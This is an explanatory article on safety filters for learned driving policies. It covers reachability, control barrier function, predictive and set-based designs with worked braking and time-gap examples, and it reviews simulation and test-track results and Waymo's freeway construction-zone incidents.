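# Safety filters for learned driving policies: from experiments to general highway driving

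## What a safety filter promises

A safety filter is software that sits between a driving controller and the car's brakes, throttle and steering. It checks each action the controller proposes, passes it on if the car could still avoid harm afterwards, and otherwise changes or replaces it. Researchers have built such filters for drones and walking robots as well as cars, and they matter more as more driving software is built with machine learning. A learned policy is a driving controller whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from hand-written rules. It may drive very well, but it comes without a proof that it will never do something terrible. A filter is an attempt to get that proof from a separate piece of software.

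### The control loop

An automated car repeats the same cycle many times a second. Its sensors (cameras, radar, lidar) take measurements. Software combines these into a state estimate, a set of numbers for the car's position, speed and heading, with similar numbers for nearby vehicles. The learned policy uses the estimate to propose a nominal action, which consists of an amount of throttle or braking and a steering angle. The filter receives both the estimate and the nominal action, and sends its output to the actuators, which turn the wheels and apply the brakes.

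A safety filter intervenes when it changes the nominal action. To determine when to intervene, it needs a backup manoeuvre, such as braking in lane. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, argues that every safety filter relies on such a fallback, even if its designers never wrote one down. The filter lets an action through only if the backup manoeuvre would still work afterwards. The manoeuvre is therefore still available at the next cycle, when the filter repeats the check, though the car may never perform it.

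This argument holds for any policy. Hsu and colleagues prove their general theorem for every possible policy, and Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, count human drivers among the possible sources of nominal actions. This is the main attraction for a team that cannot predict exactly what its large neural network will do. An ideal filter also changes the nominal action as little as possible, so the car keeps the policy's skill whenever the policy is driving safely.

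### Why the policy has no proof of its own

An old-fashioned cruise control adjusts the throttle in proportion to the error in speed. An engineer can describe the controller and the car with one short equation and work out on paper how the speed will behave from any starting point. This is much harder for a neural network, which is a vast equation whose terms nobody chose individually. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the difficulty to the training data. Much of what the controller does comes from that data rather than a specification, so an argument for its safety is only as good as the data's coverage. Dangerous cases are rare and expensive to record, and roads keep changing after the data is collected.

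The obvious alternative is to drive the car many miles and count the failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many miles that would take. The fatality rate on American roads was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car fails with probability F on each mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse than the human rate, a developer needs 275 million miles without a death, because a car with exactly the human rate would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Estimating the car's fatality rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, assuming the rate is close to the human one.

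Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would need 12.5 years for the smaller figure and about 400 for the larger. Fleets have grown since. The robotaxi company Waymo had 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation in mid-2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. At the same pace that fleet would need about four months for the smaller figure and a little over ten years for the larger. But the miles are evidence about the software that drove them, and Waymo updated the software on all those vehicles between 16 and 29 June 2026. Some of the older evidence presumably carries over after an update; how much is hard to say. (Ordinary crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, and in the best case a few million miles can settle those.)

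A safety filter offers a way to avoid the counting because its proof covers every situation in a set, including those no test car has encountered.

### Safe states and a braking car

The proof needs a little notation. The state x collects the numbers that describe the car and its surroundings at one moment. The action u is what the actuators do, and it has limits, since brakes can only brake so hard. The disturbance d stands for whatever else moves the state: gusts of wind, worn parts, errors in the equations themselves. A model then gives the rate at which the state changes,

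ẋ = f(x, u, d),

and the designers mark certain states as harmful, for instance all those in which the car overlaps another object.

Hess and colleagues illustrate the idea with a minimal example. A car moves in a straight line towards an obstacle and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the car is safe only while it is at least v²/(2·5) from the obstacle. At 6 m/s that is 3.6 m. The car starts 8 m away at 6 m/s, under a policy that never brakes. The simplest kind of filter does nothing for the first 4.4 m, or roughly three quarters of a second. When the car is 3.6 m from the obstacle, the filter takes over and brakes fully, and the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle.

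If the car is 3 m away at the same speed, a check that looks only for contact would pass it. Yet full braking would still leave it moving at about 2.4 m/s when it reaches the obstacle, so the crash is already unavoidable. Hess and colleagues call such states potential collision states, meaning that nothing has gone wrong yet, but under some disturbance that the model allows, no action can prevent the harm. Wabersich and colleagues make the same point with a car on a bend. If the steering fails to match the curve for a fraction of a second, the car is still on the road but may have no way to stay there.

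A safe set is a set of states from which the car can keep the constraints satisfied from then on. It therefore leaves out the potential collision states as well as the harmful ones. Mathematically, the set is forward invariant, which means that a system that starts inside it stays inside it. To check this for the braking car, let s be the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed, and m = s − v²/10 the distance to spare. The car is in the safe set while m is zero or more. When m reaches zero, the filter brakes at 5 m/s². From then on, s shrinks at the rate v, and v²/10 shrinks at the rate (2v/10)·5, which is also v. So m stays at zero, and the car remains on the edge of the safe set until it stops.

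When there are disturbances, the check must succeed against the worst one that the bounds allow. If a downhill slope could reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s², the filter must plan on 4 m/s² instead of 5, and the safe distance at 6 m/s grows from 3.6 m to 4.5 m. Such margins add up and shrink the safe set. Hsu and colleagues point out that finding some safe set is usually easy (a robot that never moves is in one), but finding one large enough to be useful is hard. They recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

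### The conditions on the guarantee

Once the designers have proved that a set is invariant, the filter's promise takes the form of a conditional. The car stays in the safe set, and so out of the harmful states, if:

- the model describes how the car and the traffic really move;
- the measurements give the true state;
- the disturbances stay within the bounds that the designers assumed;
- the harmful states include everything that ought to count as harm;
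- the car starts in the safe set.

Some filters replace the fixed bounds on disturbances with probabilities. Their guarantee is weaker because it allows a small chance of failure even when every assumption is true.

A safety guarantee is a list of conditions under which a particular class of failure will not happen. Hsu and colleagues make this point in response to the common complaint that this kind of work pursues absolute safety, which nobody can deliver. Somebody still has to show that the conditions hold on the road where the car is driving, and the filter cannot do that. Hess and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the probability of reaching an uncontrollable state would fall to zero if designers had complete knowledge of the disturbances, the states and the input limits, but that with real sensors and models, a filter can only lower it.

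The conditions can fail in two ways. One is a model simplification, which is a difference between the filter's equations and the real car, sensors or traffic. Suppose rain reduces the car's braking from 5 m/s² to 3 m/s². The car now needs 6 m to stop from 6 m/s, but the filter still doesn't brake until the obstacle is 3.6 m away, so the car hits it at about 3.8 m/s. The proof is still correct, but only for a car with better grip.

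A constraint simplification is a difference between the condition the filter enforces and what safe driving requires. Suppose the filter enforces only that the car must not hit anything ahead of it. Even if every measurement and equation is exact, it can then brake to a stop in a fast lane for an empty cardboard box, leaving a lorry behind it with no room to brake. Better tyre physics, which would help in the rain, would not fix this problem.

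Engineers limit both problems partly by restricting where the car drives. They specify an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which they intend the system to drive. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which covers its driverless service in California, begins with the type of roadway and maps the areas of operation. But an ODD is written in different terms from a filter's assumptions. An ODD might list "freeways, including in rain", while a proof might assume at least 5 m/s² of braking. The guarantee then covers the whole ODD only if the car can brake that hard on every wet freeway in it.

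### What a general highway adds

In an experiment, researchers can control most of the conditions. They choose the speed, road surface and other vehicles, and they can stop the run when something looks wrong. On an ordinary highway, they control very little of this.

Speed does the most to make an error more serious, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 m/s (about 67 miles per hour), the car needs 90 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s² and 150 m if it brakes at 3 m/s². If the filter assumes 5 m/s² and starts braking 90 m from an obstacle, but the car only manages 3 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 19 m/s, whereas the same error at 6 m/s caused a bump.

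More lanes put more vehicles into the state, and collisions can then happen at the side and rear as well as the front. A vehicle that merges into the gap ahead can suddenly remove most of the car's stopping distance, so the car may leave its safe set even if it has made no error. Designers can prevent this by assuming that any neighbouring vehicle might merge at any moment, but the safe set may then become so small that the car can hardly use the road. Bad weather reduces both tyre grip and sensor range, so two of the conditions are likely to fail at the same time.

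Roadworks change what counts as safe. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and on 18 May another seven drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the system may have failed to recognise the zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall concerned a complete driving system, not a safety filter like those in the research papers, but the causes correspond quite well to the two simplifications. Missing a construction zone in the state estimate is an error in the model of the world, while ranking a detected zone below other hazards is an error about what safe driving requires.

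Those thirteen cases also show why long unsupervised operation differs from a test. Waymo said in May that its cars safely pass construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day" (SFist, 2026). At that rate, there were roughly 380,000 safe passages between 11 April and 18 May, compared with the thirteen entries. Waymo's figure does not separate freeways from city streets, so the failure rate on freeways must have been higher than these numbers imply, but a test programme with a few hundred construction zones might well have met no failures. The failures also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software may all fail in the same unusual place, and a calculation that treats every mile as independent does not account for this.

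Waymo updated its software in June and returned to the freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The department wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and reported no collisions or injuries on Route 101. A filter designed to prevent only collisions might therefore not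 have intervened there.

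## How the main filters choose an action

Safety filters differ in how they check that the car could still avoid harm after an action, and in how much of that work they do while the car is moving rather than beforehand. Most research concerns four designs.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

One approach is to work out in advance, for every state the car might be in, whether the car can still avoid harm. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis does this by treating control as a game in which one player chooses the car's actions to keep it out of the harmful states and the other chooses disturbances to push it into them. A state belongs to the safe set if the first player can win from there against a perfect opponent.

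Rufus Isaacs studied such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Hsu and colleagues recount how he turned a game with a winner and a loser into one with a numerical score. A chase, for example, can be scored by the closest distance between the two parties, and the best strategies for the scored game are also the best for the chase. For a car, the score comes from a margin g(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative when the car and the obstacle overlap. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it starts at x and both players play perfectly.

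A computer finds V by working backwards. It sets V equal to g at the last time step and then applies this rule to each earlier step k:

Vₖ(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of [ min over d of Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u, d)) ] }

Here f gives the next state rather than a rate of change. Under this rule, the smallest margin from now on is the lesser of the present margin and the smallest margin from the next state on. The computer repeats the calculation until V stops changing. The states with V ≥ 0 then form the largest safe set that the model allows.

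For the braking car described earlier, with no disturbance, V is the distance to spare, s − v²/10. At 6 m/s and 3 m from the obstacle, V is −0.6 m because the car needs 3.6 m to stop.

While the car is driving, the filter only has to look up V. If V would still be zero or more after the nominal action and the worst disturbance, the filter passes the action unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest worst-case V. Engineers call this filter least restrictive because no other filter with the same model and guarantee could leave the policy more freedom. But it does nothing until the car reaches the edge of the safe set, and if the policy keeps choosing actions that would leave the set, control switches rapidly between the policy and the filter. Designers reduce this chattering by holding the safe action for a minimum time or blending the two actions near the edge.

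The main problem is the size of the table, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wabersich and colleagues computed V for a pendulum balanced upright, which has only two state variables, its angle and its rate of turn. The calculation took about a minute on a laptop, using a grid of 101 by 201 points. With 100 points per variable, a grid has ten thousand points for two variables and a trillion for six. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Following one car in a straight line takes three variables, the two speeds and the gap. Adding the position and speed of one vehicle in each neighbouring lane brings the total to seven, not counting any variables for steering.

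### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) filter replaces the table with a formula. The designer supplies a function h of the state that is zero or more inside the chosen safe set and negative outside it. A theorem that Nagumo proved in 1942 says, roughly, that such a set is forward invariant exactly when h never falls at a state on the set's edge. A filter that enforced only this would still wait until the last moment. A CBF filter imposes a condition throughout the set:

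dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero at zero and grows with h, so h may fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero. A common choice is α(h) = kh, where k is a positive constant. The fastest fall this allows is an exponential decay, which approaches zero but never reaches it. For h to count as a control barrier function, every state in the set must have at least one allowed action that satisfies the condition.

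In many vehicle models the action enters linearly, so that ẋ = A(x) + B(x)u. The condition is then a linear constraint on u. Writing û for the nominal action, the filter solves this problem in every cycle:

minimise ½‖u − û‖²

subject to ∇h(x)·(A(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)), with u within the input limits.

The gradient ∇h lists how fast h changes with each state variable, so the left-hand side of the constraint is dh/dt. A problem with a squared objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and standard solvers can solve small ones quickly. The solution is the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

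### The time-gap filter, worked through

Gunter, Nice and colleagues, in *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, built a filter of this kind for car following and installed it on a Toyota RAV4. It enforces a minimum time gap, where the time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed. Let s be the gap in metres, v the car's speed, vₗ the leader's speed and T the minimum time gap. Then

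h = s − T·v

is zero when the time gap is exactly T and positive when it is longer. In the model, the gap changes at the difference between the two speeds, and the car's speed changes at exactly the commanded acceleration u:

ds/dt = vₗ − v and dv/dt = u.

Differentiating h gives

dh/dt = ds/dt − T·dv/dt = vₗ − v − T·u.

With α(h) = kh, the CBF condition becomes

vₗ − v − T·u ≥ −k(s − T·v),

and solving for u gives the bound

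u ≤ (vₗ − v)/T + (k/T)(s − T·v).

The quadratic program has only one action and one constraint, so its solution is the smaller of the nominal acceleration and the bound. The leader's acceleration does not appear in the bound, because h depends on the leader's position but not on its speed.

Gunter and colleagues chose T = 2 s to match the "two-second rule" that drivers learn, and k = 0.1 per second based on earlier papers and driver comfort. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 70 m behind a leader doing 25 m/s. The minimum gap at 30 m/s is 60 m, so h = 10 m. The first term of the bound is (25 − 30)/2 = −2.5 m/s², and the second is (0.1/2)·10 = 0.5 m/s², so the bound is −2.0 m/s². The filter therefore brakes at 2.0 m/s² if the policy proposes to hold its speed, but does not change the action if the policy is already braking at 3 m/s².

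The braking soon eases. If the leader stays at 25 m/s and the policy keeps proposing a steady speed, the equations give a speed of 26.1 m/s, a gap of 58 m and braking of only 0.2 m/s² after five seconds. By then h has fallen to 6.1 m. It keeps falling, more and more slowly, as the car settles about 50 m behind its leader.

The constant k determines how early the filter intervenes. At the same two speeds, a policy that holds its speed first reaches the bound when (k/T)·h = 2.5 m/s². With k = 0.1, this happens at h = 50 m, a gap of 110 m, and the braking that follows peaks at about 0.3 m/s². With k = 1, it happens at a gap of 65 m, and the braking peaks at about 1.25 m/s². The gentler setting therefore overrides the policy while the car still has almost twice the distance it needs.

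A computer applies the bound at intervals rather than continuously, and the proof has to allow for this. In one step of length Δt, h can fall by at most about k·h·Δt, so it stays positive as long as k·Δt is less than 1. Gunter and colleagues ran their filter 20 times a second, so any k below 20 would meet this condition. A more serious problem is that the bound has no lower limit, so it can require harder braking than the car can deliver.

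Hess and colleagues ran a CBF filter on their braking car, with the distance to spare as h and α(h) = 2h. A car coasting at 6 m/s uses up its spare distance at 6 m/s, and the condition allows at most 2h per second, so the filter starts to brake when h is 3 m and the obstacle is 6.6 m away. Its braking builds up smoothly and never exceeds the car's limit of 5 m/s². The switching filter did not brake until the obstacle was 3.6 m away, and then it braked as hard as it could.

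Running all of this takes little compute, but finding h is difficult. For the time gap it took one line. There is no general method for a car that steers among several others, and hand-built functions tend to enclose a much smaller safe set than V does. Where V is smooth, it is itself a valid CBF, but using it requires computing V. The filter also picks the action nearest to the policy's at each instant, even if a slightly larger correction now would avoid several later.

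### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs neither a table of V nor a formula for the whole safe set. The designer supplies only a small terminal safe set, a set of states in which a known controller can keep the car safe indefinitely. Standing still clear of obstacles is the obvious example. In every cycle the filter then searches for a plan of N steps that starts with the nominal action, or something close to it, and ends in that set. In the basic version given by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the search is this optimisation problem:

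minimise ‖û − u₀‖ over the actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}

subject to:

- x₀ is the current state;
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) at every step;
- every xᵢ satisfies the safety constraints, and every uᵢ is within the input limits;
- x_N is in the terminal safe set.

The filter applies u₀, discards the rest of the plan, and solves the problem again in the next cycle. Only u₀ has to resemble the policy's nominal action, so the later actions can be as crude as full braking. If some valid plan begins with the nominal action, the minimum is zero and the filter passes that action unchanged.

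Without the last constraint, a plan could satisfy every safety condition for N steps and finish at full speed a metre from a wall. The terminal set prevents this and also lets the filter recover when a search fails. Suppose the filter found a plan in the last cycle but cannot find a new one now. The remaining N − 1 steps of the old plan still lead into the terminal set, so a search with a horizon one step shorter is guaranteed to have a solution. If searches at the full horizon keep failing, the horizon shrinks until the car reaches the terminal set, where the terminal controller takes over. With an exact model, one successful search at the start is enough to keep the car safe from then on.

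Hess and colleagues planned over 30 steps of 0.05 s for the braking car and used standing still short of the obstacle as the terminal set. The filter braked at almost the same point as the least restrictive filter, without being given the formula for the safe set. But 30 steps last only 1.5 s, and a car braking at 5 m/s² can slow by at most 7.5 m/s in that time. Above 7.5 m/s, the filter finds no plan, even if the obstacle is a kilometre away. A car doing 30 m/s would need 6 s to stop, or 120 steps of the same length.

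When the model is inexact, the car drifts from its plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for this by tightening the constraints a little more at each step of the plan. With the settings they used to swing up a simulated pendulum, the end of a 20-step plan had to stay within about 62% of each limit. They also make the plan avoid regions where the model, fit to data, is too uncertain. The error bounds, and therefore the guarantee, then hold with a chosen probability.

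On the upright pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues found that the predictive filter needed several orders of magnitude more computation while running than the designs that do their computation in advance. For a car, the equations are nonlinear, which makes it hard to guarantee that the solver will finish before the next cycle. If it doesn't, the filter can fall back on the last plan it found.

### Set-based online verification

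The predictive filter's constraints must specify the harmful states, but on a road most of these are collisions with other vehicles, and nobody knows exactly where those vehicles will be in three seconds. Set-based online verification deals with this by computing everywhere they could be. Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated the idea in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. Verification happens online because every traffic situation is different. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that even after grouping similar scenarios, developers would have too many to verify beforehand.

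The input is usually a whole trajectory from the car's motion planner rather than a single action. In each planning cycle the verifier does the following:

1. For each nearby road user, it computes the set of all places that road user could occupy during each future time interval, given limits on acceleration and the traffic rules that the designers assume everyone obeys.
2. It takes the first part of the intended trajectory and attaches a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill.
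3. It checks that the space the car would occupy along this combined path never overlaps any of the predicted sets, and that the path ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely.
4. If the check succeeds, the car carries out the first part of the trajectory. If not, it follows the fail-safe manoeuvre from the last successful check.

The output is therefore either the planner's own trajectory or a backup that has already passed. Some versions do more in step 4. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the planner keeps adjusting a rejected trajectory and uses the old backup only if no adjusted version passes. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each component that proposes a manoeuvre to supply a fail-safe trajectory with it.

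The proof works by induction, as it does for the predictive filter. If the car has a verified backup now, it either finds another or uses the one it has. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) states the proof's two assumptions, that the car starts with a safe plan and that the predicted sets are either exact or too large. Sets that are too large restrict the car more than necessary, but the proof fails if they are too small.

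The range of positions a vehicle could reach grows quickly. If the vehicle may accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², the range is 5 m wide after one second and 45 m wide after three, before adding the vehicle's length. This is a strong reason to keep the fail-safe manoeuvre short, which means braking hard. Stopping from 30 m/s takes 7.5 s at 4 m/s² but 3.75 s at 8 m/s². *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise, because gentler braking would have required longer predictions and the car would have rejected too many reasonable trajectories.

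Assuming that other road users obey traffic rules keeps the sets to a manageable size. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car will not cause an accident as long as others obey the rules. A planner can still use a less cautious forecast for everything except the safety check. *SanDRA* (2025), which verifies driving decisions made by a large language model, predicts the most likely movements of other vehicles to handle interactions with them and uses the full sets to check safety.

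The amount of computation varies with the traffic. Gruber and Althoff handle this in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* by first computing a quick, overcautious answer from a coarse model, then refining it if time remains. Pek judged earlier versions of these methods too slow for planners that update 20 or more times a second.

### What each design needs in advance

| Design | Needed before driving | Work in each cycle | Main cost |
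|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi | Model, disturbance bounds, harmful states, and V at every grid point | Look up V | Grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| CBF | Model, and a function h with a proof that some allowed action always satisfies the condition | Solve a small quadratic program | Finding h |
| Predictive | Model, constraints, and a terminal safe set with its controller | Search for an N-step plan | Nonlinear optimisation against the clock |
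| Set-based | Model of the car, limits on how others may move, and a type of fail-safe manoeuvre | Predict the sets and check for overlap | Grows with traffic and with the length of the prediction |

The harmful states are hard to specify in advance for Hamilton-Jacobi filters, because a car discovers most obstacles only as it drives. Hess and colleagues describe a common solution. Designers prove offline that a set is invariant within some standard region, such as a stretch of clear lane, and the car then checks while driving that the region around it is clear. The predictive and set-based designs can account for new obstacles in every cycle, but this takes computing time.

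By comparison, the time-gap filter needs only the car's own speed, radar measurements of the gap and the leader's speed, and two constants. It doesn't need the car's mass or tyre grip, but only because its model assumes that the car will accelerate exactly as commanded.

Wabersich and colleagues compared the designs, apart from set-based verification, on the upright pendulum. The motor could apply at most 3 N·m, and the pendulum could lean by about 17 degrees. For six seconds, the nominal controller applied full torque, first in one direction and then in the other. All the filters kept the pendulum within its limits. The predictive filter with a 20-step horizon changed the nominal action least overall, and the same filter with a 2-step horizon changed it most. The CBF filter acted smoothly but had a smaller safe set than the Hamilton-Jacobi filter. The team also simulated an ideal filter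 that was given the controller's entire future output in advance. It intervened only during the first 1.8 seconds and did far better than the others. A real filter can't have this information because the policy hasn't yet computed its future actions.

### Learned barrier functions

When nobody can write down a suitable h, researchers can train a neural network to take its place. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, start from recorded trajectories in which every state has a label, safe or unsafe. They train a network ĥ(x) by minimising a sum of penalties. The network incurs a penalty wherever:

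- ĥ is not clearly positive at a safe state, or not clearly negative at an unsafe one;
- a recorded step to a safe state breaks the CBF condition;
- a recorded step to an unsafe state satisfies the condition, since the filter ought to have ruled that action out;
- ĥ jumps sharply from one state to the next.

After training, ĥ goes into the same quadratic program as a hand-derived h. If the equations of motion are also unknown, a second network learns A(x) and B(x) from the same recordings.

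Nobody has shown that the theorem about barrier functions applies to the trained network. The theorem requires the condition to hold at every state in the set, but training only reduces the average violation at the states in the recordings. That average can be small even if the violation is large at some states, and a violation at a single point on the set's boundary can be enough to let the car leave. Three lines of algebra covered every possible gap and speed for the time-gap filter, but no comparable argument covers a network with many thousands of fitted weights.

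The filter changes the policy's actions, so the car reaches states that the recordings may not contain, where ĥ is unreliable. One remedy is to collect new data with the filter running, retrain the filter, and repeat until the states in the training data match those the car reaches. Statistical bounds can then give a guarantee with some probability, but collecting the data means driving with a partly trained filter. Tabbara and Sibai instead add a penalty that lowers ĥ at states the car would reach by taking random actions, so that the filter favours familiar states over unfamiliar ones, even when both are safe. In four simulated tasks, two of navigation and two of robot locomotion, their filters kept the system safe more reliably than earlier learned ones. This is good evidence that the method helps, though it does not restore the proof.

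Checking a learned function at sampled states can prove that the condition holds throughout a set, if the samples are dense enough. Suppose the margin by which the condition holds changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and every state in the set lies within a distance δ of a tested sample. If the margin is at least L·δ at every sample, the condition holds throughout the set. However, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, the same problem that made the Hamilton-Jacobi grid impractical.

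He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, make the barrier function depend on the action as well as the state. The filter can then check an action directly, without using a model to predict where it leads, so there is no model error to add to the learning error. The function can be trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error), which needs no prior knowledge of a safe controller, but the learning error could then be any size, so safety isn't guaranteed. He and colleagues show that if designers have a safe expert controller to learn from and can put an upper bound on the learning error, tightening the constraints to match restores the guarantee. Establishing that bound for a real car would be a substantial task.

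For anyone who wants to keep the proof, the most promising option may be to use the network for something the proof doesn't depend on. Hsu and colleagues describe filters in which a network generates the backup manoeuvre and an ordinary calculation checks it by computing all the states the car could reach under the worst disturbances the bounds allow. If the manoeuvre fails, the filter falls back on one that passed earlier. Bad training makes the filter intervene more often, but it cannot make an unsafe manoeuvre pass as long as the model and the bounds hold.

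## What simulations and test tracks have shown

Only experiments can show whether the computer finishes every cycle in time and whether the equations describe the real car closely enough, regardless of what a designer has proved about the filter. Early experiments were small. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich used a predictive filter to keep a miniature remote-controlled car on its racetrack, with either a human or a neural network driving. Later work used simulated highways and full-size vehicles.

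### Simulated roads and traffic

The clearest comparison of a policy with and without its filter comes from *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025). They designed the filter to keep a car between the edges of real roads, which maps often store as chains of short straight segments. A barrier function needs a smooth gradient, but the gradient of the distance to such a chain can jump where two segments meet. Xu and colleagues therefore used a slightly different distance, which blends the directions of neighbouring segments. They covered the car with three circles and required each to stay clear of both road edges, which makes six constraints.

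The nominal actions came from a reinforcement-learning policy deliberately left undertrained. The policy drove five 30-second runs on each of four maps: a model-scale testbed, a highway interchange in Germany, an urban intersection and an invented intersection with winding lanes. Whenever the car hit a road edge, the simulator put it back at a random place. Without the filter, the policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions per run on the four maps, for a total of 364 in ten minutes of simulated driving. With the filter, it had none in another ten minutes. A cycle took less than 25 milliseconds.

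The simulated car was 16 cm long, though, and could accelerate or brake at 40 m/s², about four times what a road car can manage on dry asphalt. It could recover from almost any mistake, so the experiment hardly tests what happens when the brakes are too weak to carry out the filter's correction. The simulation also had no other vehicles. Highway roadworks cause sudden lane narrowings and detours, and Xu and colleagues warn that either could leave the quadratic program without a solution, especially with tight input limits.

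Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) added traffic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*. They trained a policy in CARLA, a driving simulator, to choose between speeding up, holding speed, slowing down and changing lane. Their safety layer is a mask rather than a barrier function. It checks the car against the nearest vehicles ahead and behind, in its own lane and the next one, to see whether the rear vehicle in each pair could still stop if the front one braked as hard as possible. The mask then rules out the actions that a fixed table lists as unsafe for that situation, and the policy picks from the rest.

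In normal three-lane traffic, the car had no collisions in 1,000 episodes of up to 40 seconds each. In adversarial tests, some neighbouring cars forced their way into its lane when it came close, and the collision rate rose to 13.4%. Each neighbouring car did this at most once per episode, with a probability of no more than one in nine. An older method in the same study, which also checks each action against a safe distance, avoided collisions in every normal two-lane episode but in only 38% of the adversarial ones. If the car is too close to the vehicles both ahead and behind and cannot safely change lane, Yan and colleagues' mask only allows it to hold speed, which is not guaranteed to be safe.

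The speeds were low for a highway. Yan and colleagues capped the car at 10 m/s (22 miles per hour) and started the surrounding traffic at 5 to 6 m/s. Stopping from 30 m/s takes nine times the distance needed from 10 m/s. The simulator also supplied the exact position and speed of every vehicle.

*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to highway speeds, averaging 18 to 22 m/s in highway-env, a simpler simulator. Its policy is a small language model that reads a text description of the traffic and decides whether to change lane. A planner then computes the acceleration and steering for the next two seconds, subject to barrier conditions on the distance to vehicles ahead and alongside. The safety layer therefore determines all of the acceleration and steering, rather than correcting a nominal action.

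The barrier conditions contain slack variables, which let the planner break a condition for a penalty in the objective. Without them, the optimisation may have no solution in dense traffic, which would leave the planner with no action to send to the actuators. But because the planner can break the conditions, they no longer guarantee anything, although the paper's full title includes the phrase "safety guarantees".

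The team ran 100 one-minute drives at each of three traffic densities, and counted a drive as a failure if it ended in a collision or an unsolvable optimisation. The success rates were 100% in light traffic, 98% in medium traffic and 84% in dense traffic. The drives in dense traffic averaged 956 m, so the 16 failures occurred in about 96 km, or one every 6 km. In light traffic the car covered about 132 km without a failure. That result rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly one per 44 km, by the arithmetic Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths.

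It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the safety layer, because the team did not test the same policy without it. Two older systems whose planners had no slack succeeded in about 30% of drives in light traffic and at most 2% in dense traffic. Shu and colleagues attribute this mostly to the missing slack. But when they reduced the slack in their own planner, success on a four-lane road fell only from 97.5% to 90%. The older systems therefore probably had other weaknesses too, though the comparison isn't decisive because the reduced version still had some slack.

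### Human drivers on closed courses

The Toyota Research Institute has tested several filters on full-size experimental cars with a motor in each wheel. A human drove in all of these tests.

*Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter* (Vörös, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that stops a driver from steering out of the lane. Its state has two variables, the car's sideways position and its heading relative to the lane. The car is in its lane when all four of its corners are, and for small heading angles the states that meet this condition form a parallelogram on a plot of the two variables. A barrier function cannot have the parallelogram's sharp corners, so the paper uses the largest ellipse that fits inside it. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 1.8 m, so a car driving parallel to the lane touches the line when it is 0.85 m off-centre, but it reaches the edge of the ellipse at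 0.60 m.

The driver took the car onto a skidpad, a large open area of asphalt, at a steady 6, 8 or 10 m/s. The computer then set a virtual lane around the car, and the driver tried to steer out of it. The filter ran 200 times a second, taking over the steering near the edge of the lane and giving it back once the car was safe. Sideways acceleration stayed below 2 m/s² throughout.

The car never left the lane, but it went slightly outside the ellipse, which should be impossible according to the proof. The model ignores sideways slip of the tyres, and the real car took a moment to turn after its wheels did. The gap between the ellipse and the lane line, 25 cm when the car is parallel to the lane, was wide enough to keep the car in the lane despite the error. Vörös and colleagues write that the filter will need to model the tyres and the flexing of the steering system before it can work at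 higher speeds.

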